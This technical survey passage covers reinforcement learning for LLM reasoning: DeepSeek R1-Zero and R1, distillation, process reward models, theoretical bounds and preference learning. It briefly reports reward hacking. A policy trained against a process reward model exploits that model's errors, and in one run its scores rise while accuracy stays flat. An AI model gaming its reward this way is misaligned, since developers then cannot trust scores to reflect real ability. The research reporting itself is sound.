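R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when it answered each problem several times and only the most common answer counted. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain these results, because R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on CNMO 2024, a Chinese olympiad held after the base model's knowledge cutoff.

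Responses grew longer throughout training, eventually reaching thousands of tokens, although the reward had no term for length. Words associated with reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became frequent after about step 8,000. One intermediate version stopped partway through an algebra solution, wrote that it was having an "aha moment", and started again.

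Some of this growth came from a higher length limit. Accuracy and response length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit, and use of "wait" surged at about the same time. Longer responses also contain more words of every kind, so the count of reflective words would rise even if the style of reasoning stayed the same.

R1-Zero was hard to use. Its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. After reasoning, it gave the user only the final answer, with no explanation. It also followed instructions poorly, scoring 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of whether responses meet stated requirements.

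*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper later in 2025, and Nature Asia gives the same AIME score. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek responded to reviewers' comments by describing the model in less human terms and adding details about its training data.

R1-Zero was trained by "reinforcement learning alone" in the sense that it had no SFT stage, but its base model had already learned from many worked solutions. The base model's training data included much mathematics, code and written-out reasoning. DeepSeek states that it did not deliberately add synthetic text to this data, but that some web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

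DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B to test whether text from earlier reasoning models, leaked into the training data, explained the result. Qwen2-Math-7B was released in August 2024, before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a large gain without text from earlier reasoning models, but 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's score.

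### What later work qualified

The result depends heavily on the base model. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models produced no meaningful gain on AIME, and the models began repeating themselves as their responses grew longer. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies in which RLVR worked less well on Llama models than on Qwen models, and in which checking and backtracking increased only if the base model already did some of both. On that evidence, RLVR amplified these habits instead of creating them.

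The longer responses are also weaker evidence of better reasoning than they first appeared. Liu and colleagues showed that GRPO's division by response length favors long wrong answers over short ones. It is unclear whether this affected R1-Zero, because the formula in DeepSeek's paper does not include that division.

The basic recipe was also harder to reproduce than its description suggests. In the *DAPO* experiments described earlier, plain GRPO scored far lower on AIME 2024 than a version with several changes to the algorithm.

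### Why DeepSeek-R1 added worked examples

DeepSeek built R1 to fix R1-Zero's faults. It says it added worked examples mainly for product reasons, because users prefer reasoning that reads naturally and stays in one language.

The examples came largely from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled its solutions to thousands of problems and kept the correct, readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model used these as a guide for rewriting more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3-Base then learned from this "cold-start" data before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek warns in its paper that the resulting first-person style reflects its own design choices and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

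Three more stages followed. The first was reinforcement learning with an added reward for the share of words in the right language. In the second, DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, added about 200,000 samples on writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again on all 800,000. The last stage was reinforcement learning with both verifiers and learned reward models.

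| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 1444 | 46.6% |
| After cold-start SFT | 59.0% | 58.0% | 1534 | 71.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 1687 | 72.0% |
| After SFT on 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 1746 | 78.1% |
| R1, after final reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 78.8% | 2029 | 83.3% |

The worked examples made the model much better at following instructions, but it started out far worse at mathematics than R1-Zero. Later training stages recovered the loss on AIME but not on CNMO, where R1 finished 9 points below R1-Zero. R1 also scored lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). Scores in competitive programming rose at every stage, but those on two tests of practical software work, SWE-Bench Verified and Aider-Polyglot, fell after the cold-start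 SFT before recovering. R1 is the better general model, but the table does not show that worked examples were necessary for strong mathematical reasoning.

### Distilling R1 into small models

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 samples, without reinforcement learning. It then compared one of them with a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning.

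| Training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, over 10,000 steps | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| SFT on samples generated with R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

DeepSeek concludes that small models improve more, and at lower cost, by learning from a strong teacher model than through their own trial and error. It adds that going beyond human intelligence may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

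The comparison doesn't isolate the training method. The distilled model learned from the output of a model about 20 times its size, which had already been through its own reinforcement learning. It trained on about 4.3 billion tokens of solutions, at an average of 5,355 tokens per sample, while the model trained on verifier feedback received about 5 million verdicts. DeepSeek also didn't match the two runs for compute or count the resources used to build the teacher. The result is useful to someone who already has R1, but it provides little evidence about which method is better for someone who has only a base model and a set of reference answers.

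### Generalization, forgetting and variety

Matsutani and colleagues summarize earlier work in which models trained with SFT tended to memorize their training tasks, while models trained with reinforcement learning did better on new tasks and kept more of their existing abilities. Researchers disagree about why reinforcement learning preserves more. Lai and colleagues attribute it to the failed rollouts, which SFT lacks. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute it to training on the model's own text, which would explain why changing only the source of the training text can change how much a model forgets.

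Thinking Machines Lab measured forgetting when it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on company documents. Accuracy on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 43%, but the model's IF-Eval score fell from 85% to 45%. When 30% of the training data was ordinary chat, accuracy rose to 36% and the IF-Eval score fell to 79%. No mixture preserved the original IF-Eval score. The experiment shows that SFT can cause forgetting, but it did not test whether RLVR causes less, and it used documents rather than worked solutions.

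Matsutani and colleagues compared the variety of solutions from public models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They sampled 256 solutions to each problem from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, another American competition. A program grouped solutions with similar wording and counted the correct and incorrect groups. Reinforcement learning reduced both counts, while SFT increased the number of correct groups but left many incorrect ones. When SFT came first, it added correct approaches and reinforcement learning then removed wrong ones, which may explain why developers so often use that order.

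The number of incorrect groups fell partly because a more accurate model produces fewer wrong solutions to group. The drop in correct groups is more informative because it happened even though more of the samples were correct. However, the measure compares strings of characters, so two wordings of the same argument can count as different approaches.

The study also split the solutions into sentences and grouped those with similar meanings into 2,000 types of step. After reinforcement learning, the models relied on fewer types. When the types were ranked by how often they appeared, frequency fell about 2.5 times as steeply down the ranking as before training. After SFT, it fell about a third as steeply, so the models used a wider range of steps and used them more evenly.

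Matsutani and colleagues did not control for training data. Most of their SFT models were ones DeepSeek had distilled from R1, while the models trained directly by reinforcement learning came from other projects that used different problems. The extra correct approaches may therefore have come from R1 rather than from SFT itself. The results held when they fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a different dataset with one solution per problem, so having several solutions per problem was not the cause. A cleaner test would use the same problems for both methods and take the SFT solutions from the model's own successful attempts.

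### Scoring every token the student writes

On-policy distillation combines the main advantages of both methods. The student trains on its own text, as in RLVR, but receives feedback on every token, as in SFT. One round works as follows:

1. The student writes a response to a problem.
2. The teacher reads the response and calculates the probability it would have given each token. This takes one pass, because the teacher doesn't have to write anything.
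3. The training program computes an advantage for each token, log π_teacher(yₜ) − log π_student(yₜ), where both probabilities depend on the problem and the student's earlier tokens.
4. A policy-gradient update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the student has written "3x −" and then writes "2". If the student gave "2" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the advantage is −3.4. If the student had instead written "6", which it gave a probability of 0.6 and the teacher 0.98, the advantage would have been +0.49. If the student then solves "3x − 2 = 2x + 5" to get x = 7, the "7" gets an advantage near zero because it follows correctly from the earlier mistake. In a real example from Thinking Machines Lab, the teacher's scores likewise penalized the phrases that led a student astray but not the wrong answer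 at the end.

Averaged over the student's responses, the on-policy distillation update reduces the reverse KL divergence, which is large when the student generates text that the teacher is unlikely to generate. SFT on a teacher's text reduces the forward KL divergence, which is large when the student gives low probability to text the teacher generates. If a teacher uses two methods equally often, SFT trains the student to use both, while on-policy distillation can leave it using only one. On-policy distillation also can't teach a method the student never samples, so it usually follows a round of SFT.

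On-policy distillation uses no verifier, so a student can be rewarded for copying the teacher's mistakes. A higher-scoring teacher also doesn't always help. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the student and teacher need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must have abilities the student's training hasn't already covered.

A model can be its own teacher if it sees a worked solution when scoring. SDPO, described earlier, used this idea with error messages and successful attempts, and outperformed GRPO on programming. But *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that self-distillation made five Qwen3 and OLMo reasoning models worse on long chains of thought.

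### The reported 50 to 100-fold speed-up

Thinking Machines Lab measured how quickly on-policy distillation could reproduce the result of reinforcement learning. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, using a low-rank adapter. They then distilled the trained model into a fresh copy of the base model, which matched the trained model's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps. Each step also took less compute because distillation worked with shorter responses and smaller batches. In total, distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning.

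That figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. If the reinforcement learning takes compute C, distillation adds between C/100 and C/50, so producing the first student takes slightly more compute than reinforcement learning alone. Distillation saves compute when one teacher trains many students. Ten separate reinforcement learning runs would take 10C, while one run and ten distillations would take between 1.1C and 1.2C, roughly one-ninth to one-eighth as much. The conditions were also ideal, because the student was identical to the model the teacher started from.

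Thinking Machines Lab uses the experiment to argue that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and that learning the strategy takes little compute once some model has found it. In another test, the student model nearly matched the teacher after training on 5,120 responses to a single problem.

The compute savings are smaller in comparisons that use a ready-made teacher. The article cites results from Qwen3's developers, who started with a distilled model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800, about a tenth as many, again not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

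In its own version, Thinking Machines Lab took the model that SFT had brought to 60% and raised it to 70% with on-policy distillation. It calculates that this step used 9 to 30 times less compute than further SFT would have. The higher figure includes the compute a teacher would need to write the extra solutions. The SFT figure is an extrapolation, because nobody ran SFT to 70%. Both routes also share the training on the first 400,000 problems, and including that stage reduces the overall saving to roughly three- or fourfold.

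### Training specialists and merging them

In 2026, several developers began using on-policy distillation to combine models. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-stage process called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. After SFT, separate copies of the model train as specialists, each with rewards suited to its subject. A single student then learns from all of them. Lambert reports that DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models also use this approach.

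To build DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek first trained a specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, by fine-tuning the base model on specialized data and then training it with GRPO (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). A unified model then learned from the specialists by on-policy distillation. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the unified model had more than ten teachers, and training compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position, not only for the token the student wrote. This makes the feedback more precise but requires more computation.

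Separate training lets each specialist use the feedback that suits its field, such as exact checks in mathematics and learned reward models elsewhere. The developer then has to decide which specialist, acting as a teacher, scores each response. *Micius-Flash* (2026) merges four specialists and sends each response to the one assigned to that type of task.

Training a student model only to imitate its teachers does little to help it surpass them. Xiaomi's next model, MiMo-V2.5, therefore adds a reward for the final result to the teacher's score for each token, as *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains. Its teachers also include models trained only by SFT and a frozen copy of the student, which helps keep the student from drifting on unfamiliar prompts.

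With these methods, "trained on verifier feedback alone" describes a stage of training better than it describes a finished model. When DeepSeek merged its specialists, the unified model learned from their probabilities rather than from verifier feedback on its own answers. The specialists had learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning, and some of their rewards came from learned models.

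Even R1-Zero, which skipped SFT, learned from worked solutions in its pre-training data. A similar experiment today would be harder to interpret, because developers now often train models on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. Lambert doubts that there is still a "true base model", one with almost no ability to produce a chain of thought, either publicly or inside labs.

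## Comparison with labels on each reasoning step

On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, but it measures how closely the student's text resembles the teacher's. A step label records whether a reasoning step is correct. Such labels address the problem of credit assignment, or working out which parts of a long attempt caused its result.

### One error in ten steps

Suppose a model writes a ten-step solution with its first error in step six. The last four steps follow correctly from that error to a wrong answer, so the verifier returns 0. If the first error is equally likely to be in any step, this score leaves log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of uncertainty about its location. GRPO penalizes all ten steps equally. A labeler who stops at the first error would mark five steps correct and the sixth wrong, so training could reward the first five and penalize only the sixth.

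A single label would settle whether a step is sound, but with verdicts alone, a learner has to find the error by comparing attempts. Suppose a solution has ten steps, one mistake ruins the answer, and the model gets each step other than the sixth right with a probability of 0.9. If the sixth step is sound, an attempt passes 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% of the time, so one failure is weak evidence against that step. Seven failures in a row with the same sixth step would happen less than 5% of the time if the step were sound. In a 50-step solution with the same error rate, it would take about 520 failures in a row to reach the same threshold.

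### Early experiments with human labels

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome supervision with process supervision, which labels each reasoning step, on school arithmetic. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports that final performance was similar, but models trained with process supervision less often reached right answers through wrong reasoning.

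Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. They started with a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human preferences and fine-tuned it to write one step per line. People then marked each step, up to the first error, as positive, negative or neutral. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get more from each expensive label, the researchers mostly had people label wrong solutions that their current process reward model (PRM) rated highly, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

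The researchers trained the PRM to predict the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score a solution. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model on final-answer checks of 100 solutions per problem. For each test problem, they sampled many solutions and kept the one with the highest score. The PRM's choices were correct on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, and its lead over the outcome model grew with the number of samples. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8%, and a majority vote 61.3%.

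The two models had learned from different solutions, so a second experiment used the same solutions for every type of label. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM labeled solutions for smaller reward models. Step labels again worked best at every dataset size. Whole-solution verdicts from the large PRM also worked better than final-answer checks, probably because the PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Some of the advantage of step labels over answer matching therefore came from more accurate verdicts, and some from marking where the errors were.

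Lightman and colleagues tested only how well a reward model selects among finished solutions. They deliberately did not train the generator by reinforcement learning, so their results don't show that step labels train a better policy. Training is a harder test for a PRM, because the policy changes in response to its scores. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verify to Amplify* that this feedback loop can produce text very different from the text the PRM was trained on.

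### Estimating step values from continuations

A program can also use the verifier to score steps without human labels. In *Math-Shepherd* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues cut a solution off after a given step, had a model finish it several times, and checked the final answers. The share that pass estimates the value of that point, meaning the probability of reaching a correct answer from there. If six of eight continuations pass after step five but only one of eight passes after step six, the estimated value falls from 0.75 to 0.125, which suggests that step six is the mistake. Math-Shepherd trains a PRM on these estimates. VinePPO uses the change in value directly as the step's advantage.

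A step's value can differ from its correctness, because a model can recover from a wrong step or fail to finish the calculation that a sound step leads to. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. They compare PRMs on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 28.9 when trained on Math-Shepherd's estimates and 56.5 when trained on PRM800K's human labels.

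The change in value makes a safer reward than the value itself. Over a whole solution, the changes add up to the final verdict minus the starting pass rate, because the values in between cancel. The starting pass rate doesn't depend on what the policy writes, so maximizing the sum of the changes also maximizes the pass rate, whichever model wrote the continuations. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a general version of this in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, and show that rewarding the values themselves can produce a worse policy. A policy rewarded this way could collect extra reward by adding harmless steps where the value is high.

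These estimates take a lot of computation. Scoring a ten-step solution with eight continuations after each of the first nine steps takes 72 continuations. On average, each is half as long as a full solution, so the model generates as much text as in 36 full solutions. If the solution has 300 tokens, scoring it takes an additional 10,800. With 100 steps, scoring takes the equivalent of 396 full solutions.

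Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate. When the true value is 0.5, the standard error is 0.18, so the drop caused by a modest mistake is hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 100 continuations per step. For one ten-step attempt, that requires generating as much text as 450 full solutions.

### Deriving token rewards from outcome labels

Cui and colleagues avoid continuations altogether in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), or PRIME. They train a second language model, π_φ, to predict the verifier's verdict. Its score for a response is

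β log [π_φ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π_ref is a frozen reference model and β is a constant. Training raises this score for responses that pass and lowers it for those that fail. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token:

β log [π_φ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

Each term is the reward for its token. One pass through each model scores the whole response, and π_φ can keep learning from new verdicts as the policy changes.

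The weakness is that a verdict constrains only the sum of the step rewards. A total of −2 for a failed ten-step solution could mean −2 on the sixth step and 0 on the rest, or −0.2 on every step. Only comparisons across many solutions can favor one division over another. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 197,000 examples with ImplicitPRM, the method on which PRIME builds. It scored 41.5 on ProcessBench, while the same model scored 63.8 when they simply asked it to check the steps. This casts doubt on the idea that the rewards identify the faulty step, though they may still be useful for training.

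### Why DeepSeek abandoned process reward models

DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) while developing R1 and gave three reasons for abandoning them. General reasoning is hard to divide into well-defined steps. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labeling doesn't scale. A policy trained against a PRM also learns to exploit the PRM's errors, and retraining the PRM takes more resources and complicates training. DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished responses, which fits the results of Lightman and colleagues. But it judged that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning didn't justify the extra computation.

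*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports similar problems with attempts to split reasoning at sentences, line breaks or special tags and score the pieces using a judge model, rules or the model's uncertainty. None of these designs helped at any of three model sizes. The rewards that looked plausible for linear algebra also differed greatly from those for logical inference.

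Step rewards can work better than outcome reward alone when the right steps are known in advance. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) rewards logical reasoning partly for matching a known trace. With outcome reward alone, performance on abductive problems, which require explaining given facts, fell below that of the pretrained model. Giving trace matching a 20% weight in the reward reversed the fall.

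### When final results are enough in theory

Practical failures may reflect poor PRMs or poor algorithms, so theorists ask how many attempts any learner would need. Jia and colleagues consider a fixed record of n attempts, each with H steps and only a total reward. Their learner fits a reward to every step so that the sums match the recorded totals, then uses the fitted rewards in place of step labels. For any new policy, the error in its estimated average reward is at most of the order of

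H^(3/2) √(C log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and 1 − δ is the probability that the bound holds. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a given state and how often the recorded attempts did so. If C stays moderate, learning from final results takes at most a power of H more attempts than learning from step labels.

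Errors in the fitted rewards could in principle cancel, with one step scored too high and another too low. Jia and colleagues show that good coverage prevents this from causing much harm. When many attempts pass through the same state, they reach and leave it by different routes. For the totals to match in every combination of routes, the total error before that state must be nearly the same on every route into it, and the total error after it must be nearly the same on every route out.

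In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculate that a learner with only trajectory-level supervision needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts to come within ε of the best average reward, a factor of H more than with step rewards.

Jia and colleagues' theorem assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. But in many mathematical solutions, a single error invalidates the result. Ren and Xie prove that when every step must succeed, a learner may need on the order of 2^H attempts, even with good coverage.

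To illustrate the difference, suppose a combination lock has ten dials with two positions each and opens only when all ten are right. If the recorded attempts set the dials at random, each dial is right half the time, so C is only 2. But only one attempt in 1,024 opens the lock, and each failure rules out just one combination. If each dial is labeled right or wrong, a single attempt reveals the whole combination.

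Redefining the state to record whether every dial so far is right makes the total reward a sum of step rewards, because only the last step earns a reward. But coverage is then poor, because random attempts rarely reach the last dial with the other nine right, and C rises from 2 to 1,024. The same problem arises with language models. Jia and colleagues note that when the state is all the text so far, covering every state means covering every complete response. If a new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each of 100 steps, C is about 4 × 10¹⁷.

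Emadi (2026) reaches another exponential bound in *The Critical Horizon*, by measuring how the effect of an early step fades. Later steps can correct an early mistake or spoil a good start, so the two cases gradually come to look alike. Suppose a fraction η of the statistical difference between them survives each later step. Detecting the difference from pass-or-fail results then takes at least on the order of

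1 / (η^(H−t) Δ²)

attempts, where t is the number of the step and Δ² is the initial difference. With a million attempts, Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, a learner can evaluate steps up to about 110 steps from the end. With η = 0.7, the limit is about 32.

The assumptions explain why these results don't contradict one another:

| How steps determine the result | Coverage | Cost of having only final results |
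|---|---|---|
| Step rewards add up | Bounded for every state and action | At most a power of H |
| Every step must succeed | Bounded for every state and action | Up to about 2^H attempts |
| The last state decides, and early differences fade | Grows exponentially with H | Exponential in the number of later steps |

Step rewards can still have an advantage over final results when the model chooses new attempts during training. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that final results are almost as informative as step rewards when coverage is bounded, requiring more attempts by a factor of about H, the number of steps. It also constructs a two-step problem in which the reward depends on d hidden numbers. Reaching a given accuracy takes about d² attempts with step rewards, but a number exponential in d with final results, so length is not the only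 source of difficulty. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a smaller gap. For n steps, step rewards reduce the number of episodes by a factor of about n/ln n, which is about 22 for 100 steps, ignoring constants.

The lower bounds don't imply that RLVR must fail on long solutions. Emadi's bound concerns judging an individual step, and a step with a very faint signal hardly affects the current pass rate. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a pass rate near 50%, a difference 100 steps from the end changes the pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. The same step may matter more once the model makes fewer mistakes in the steps that follow. Emadi tested the decay on artificial chains with ten states, so the test doesn't establish how quickly the signal fades in a language model's reasoning.

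A pretrained model also starts with far better coverage than random dial settings. If it solves a problem with probability p, a policy that produced only its passing solutions, in the same proportions, would be 1/p times as likely as the model to write each of them. C is therefore 10 at a pass rate of 10% and a million at a pass rate of one in a million, however long the solutions are. The exponential bounds are most relevant to problems the model almost never solves, where groups of rollouts usually provide no training signal for GRPO.

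Step checks could help most on those problems, and they need not cover every step. In Emadi's example with a limit of 32 steps, three evenly spaced checks are enough to keep every step of a 100-step solution within range. Balcan and colleagues show how checks can help a weak model build a solution. If a model gets each of ten steps right half the time, it completes the solution once in 1,024 attempts on average. With a perfect checker that lets it retry each step, it needs an average of about 20 tries at individual steps.

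### Learning to check steps from final verdicts

A model can learn to check steps without step labels to train on. Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), trains a judge instead of a problem solver. The judge reads a problem and a finished solution, writes out its reasoning, labels every step, and predicts whether the solution is correct. Its reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the whole response, including the step labels, although nothing checks those labels directly. Careful checking should lead to better predictions, so training should make such checking more common.

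TIPS raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2 using 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. The best other trained PRM in the comparison, which has 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3. In a shorter test on the Instruct version of the model, TIPS gained 13.9 points when the judge wrote out its reasoning, but only 0.7 when it gave only labels.

Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much information the judge's reasoning contains about the true step labels. The bound equals the initial uncertainty about the outcome, minus the entropy of the judge's error rate, minus any uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. If the outcome is initially equally likely to be right or wrong, the judge errs 10% of the time, and the step labels determine the outcome, the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits. The bound cannot exceed 1 bit, whereas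 locating an error among ten steps takes 3.3 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the strong ProcessBench score, which is an experimental finding.

The transfer from final verdicts to step labels can also fail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at judging outcomes, but its step labels improved briefly and then got worse. A version already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both. On tool-use tasks, average gains in finding the first error were only 2.5 to 5.4 points, perhaps because these tasks often fail when the model omits an action rather than when it takes a visibly wrong step.

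Better error-finding made little difference to how well the judge chose between solutions. Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 72.8% before TIPS and 73.3% after when choosing among eight solutions to each problem. Fan and colleagues did not use the trained judge to train a policy, so its value as a source of step rewards remains untested.

### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) use a PRM to train a policy in *VeriGate*, but only when every rollout in a group fails the verifier's check. PRM scores then replace the missing signal. If a group contains both passes and failures, training proceeds exactly as in GRPO. All-fail groups were common. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems.

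In an all-fail group, the credit for a step is the sum of the PRM's scores from that step to the end. If the PRM gives 0.9 to each of the first five steps in the earlier example and 0.1 to each of the rest, step one gets 5.0 and step six gets 0.5. VeriGate then subtracts the average over all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation, so a habit that multiplies every score in the group by the same factor doesn't increase the credit.

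Adding positive scores can give a longer solution more credit than a shorter one of the same quality. Emadi makes a related point about sums: if each of 100 steps is 99% likely to be right, a solution has 99 correct steps on average but is entirely correct only 37% of the time.

The averages below cover six mathematics tests for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
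| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| PRM score for the whole solution, replacing the verifier | 10.0% |
| The same PRM score, only for all-fail groups | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step scores for every group | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

When the PRM replaced the verifier in a separate run on hard problems, the policy's PRM scores rose quickly while its accuracy stayed almost flat. Its solutions became long and orderly but remained wrong, and a different PRM rated them poorly. DeepSeek described this kind of exploitation. Restricting the PRM to all-fail groups prevented most of the damage.

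VeriGate's gains are smaller than its headline figures suggest. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. In percentage points, the gains over GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6. For the larger model, about 70% of the gain comes from one more correct answer on AIME and three more on AMC. The smaller model beats Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, by 1.2 points.

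It is unclear whether these gains would hold at equal compute, because Agrawal and colleagues don't report that comparison. By a common estimate, a model uses two operations per parameter to read or write a token and six to train on it. Their 7-billion-parameter PRM therefore uses more compute to read a solution than the 1.5-billion-parameter policy uses to generate it and train on it. If 40% of groups need the PRM, it increases the compute for training the policy by roughly half, not counting the compute used to build the PRM. GRPO could use that extra compute to generate 12 rollouts per problem instead of eight, which would also leave fewer groups with no success. TANGO and STRIDE, the step-based methods that beat GRPO in the earlier comparison, likewise ran for the same number of steps as GRPO but used extra compute on a second model.

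## Comparison with pairwise preferences

Labeling a reasoning step requires working out whether it is correct, whereas a person giving a preference only has to read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Liu and colleagues note in their survey of learning from human feedback that choosing between responses is often much easier than writing an ideal answer, and that for qualities such as tone or creativity there may be no single correct answer to write.

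### Turning choices into updates

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts by fitting a reward model to the choices. This is typically a pretrained language model with a new output layer that produces a single score, r. The Bradley-Terry model, introduced earlier, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers A to B, σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Fitting makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of

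−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose attempt A at the earlier algebra problem ends in x = 11, attempt B ends in x = 7, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.2. The gap of 0.8 means the model predicts that 69% of people will prefer A. If a person chooses A, the loss is 0.37, and the update widens the gap with a weight of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.17, and the update narrows the gap with a weight of 0.69. The updates cancel on average when 69% of people choose A.

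The policy then trains on these scores, usually with PPO and a KL penalty of strength β. The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.8 makes the ratio of A's probability to B's about 3,000 times what it was under the reference model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reverses this formula to do without a reward model. If the best policy determines the gaps between scores, then r(y) must equal β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] plus a constant shared by every response to the prompt. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, which leaves a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference model:

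−log σ(β log [π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)])

At the start, the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the loss with β = 0.1 falls only to 0.63, so the updates continue. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall even while A becomes less likely, as long as B's probability falls by a larger factor.

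### What a choice leaves open

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so no number of comparisons can show whether a response is correct. If the two attempts had ended in x = 7 and x = 9, a person could still prefer the one with tidier algebra, but a verifier would mark both wrong.

GRPO also compares responses within a group, so in training, verifier feedback and pairwise preferences differ most when both attempts get the same verdict. If both fail, GRPO makes no update, while a preference moves the policy towards one of the wrong answers. That may help if the preferred attempt is nearly correct, but not if it is only more persuasive. If both pass, a preference can still move the policy towards the clearer solution.

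A choice between two answers also combines several judgments. In an example Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The person preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't show whether the name, the advice or the extra detail decided it. An answer matcher would have checked only the name.

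Choices between unfinished solutions are even harder to interpret. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge a partial solution by where they expect it to lead and by what else the writer could have done. If they are right, it is a mistake to treat the choice as a reward for the steps written so far.

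### Even splits and overlooked differences

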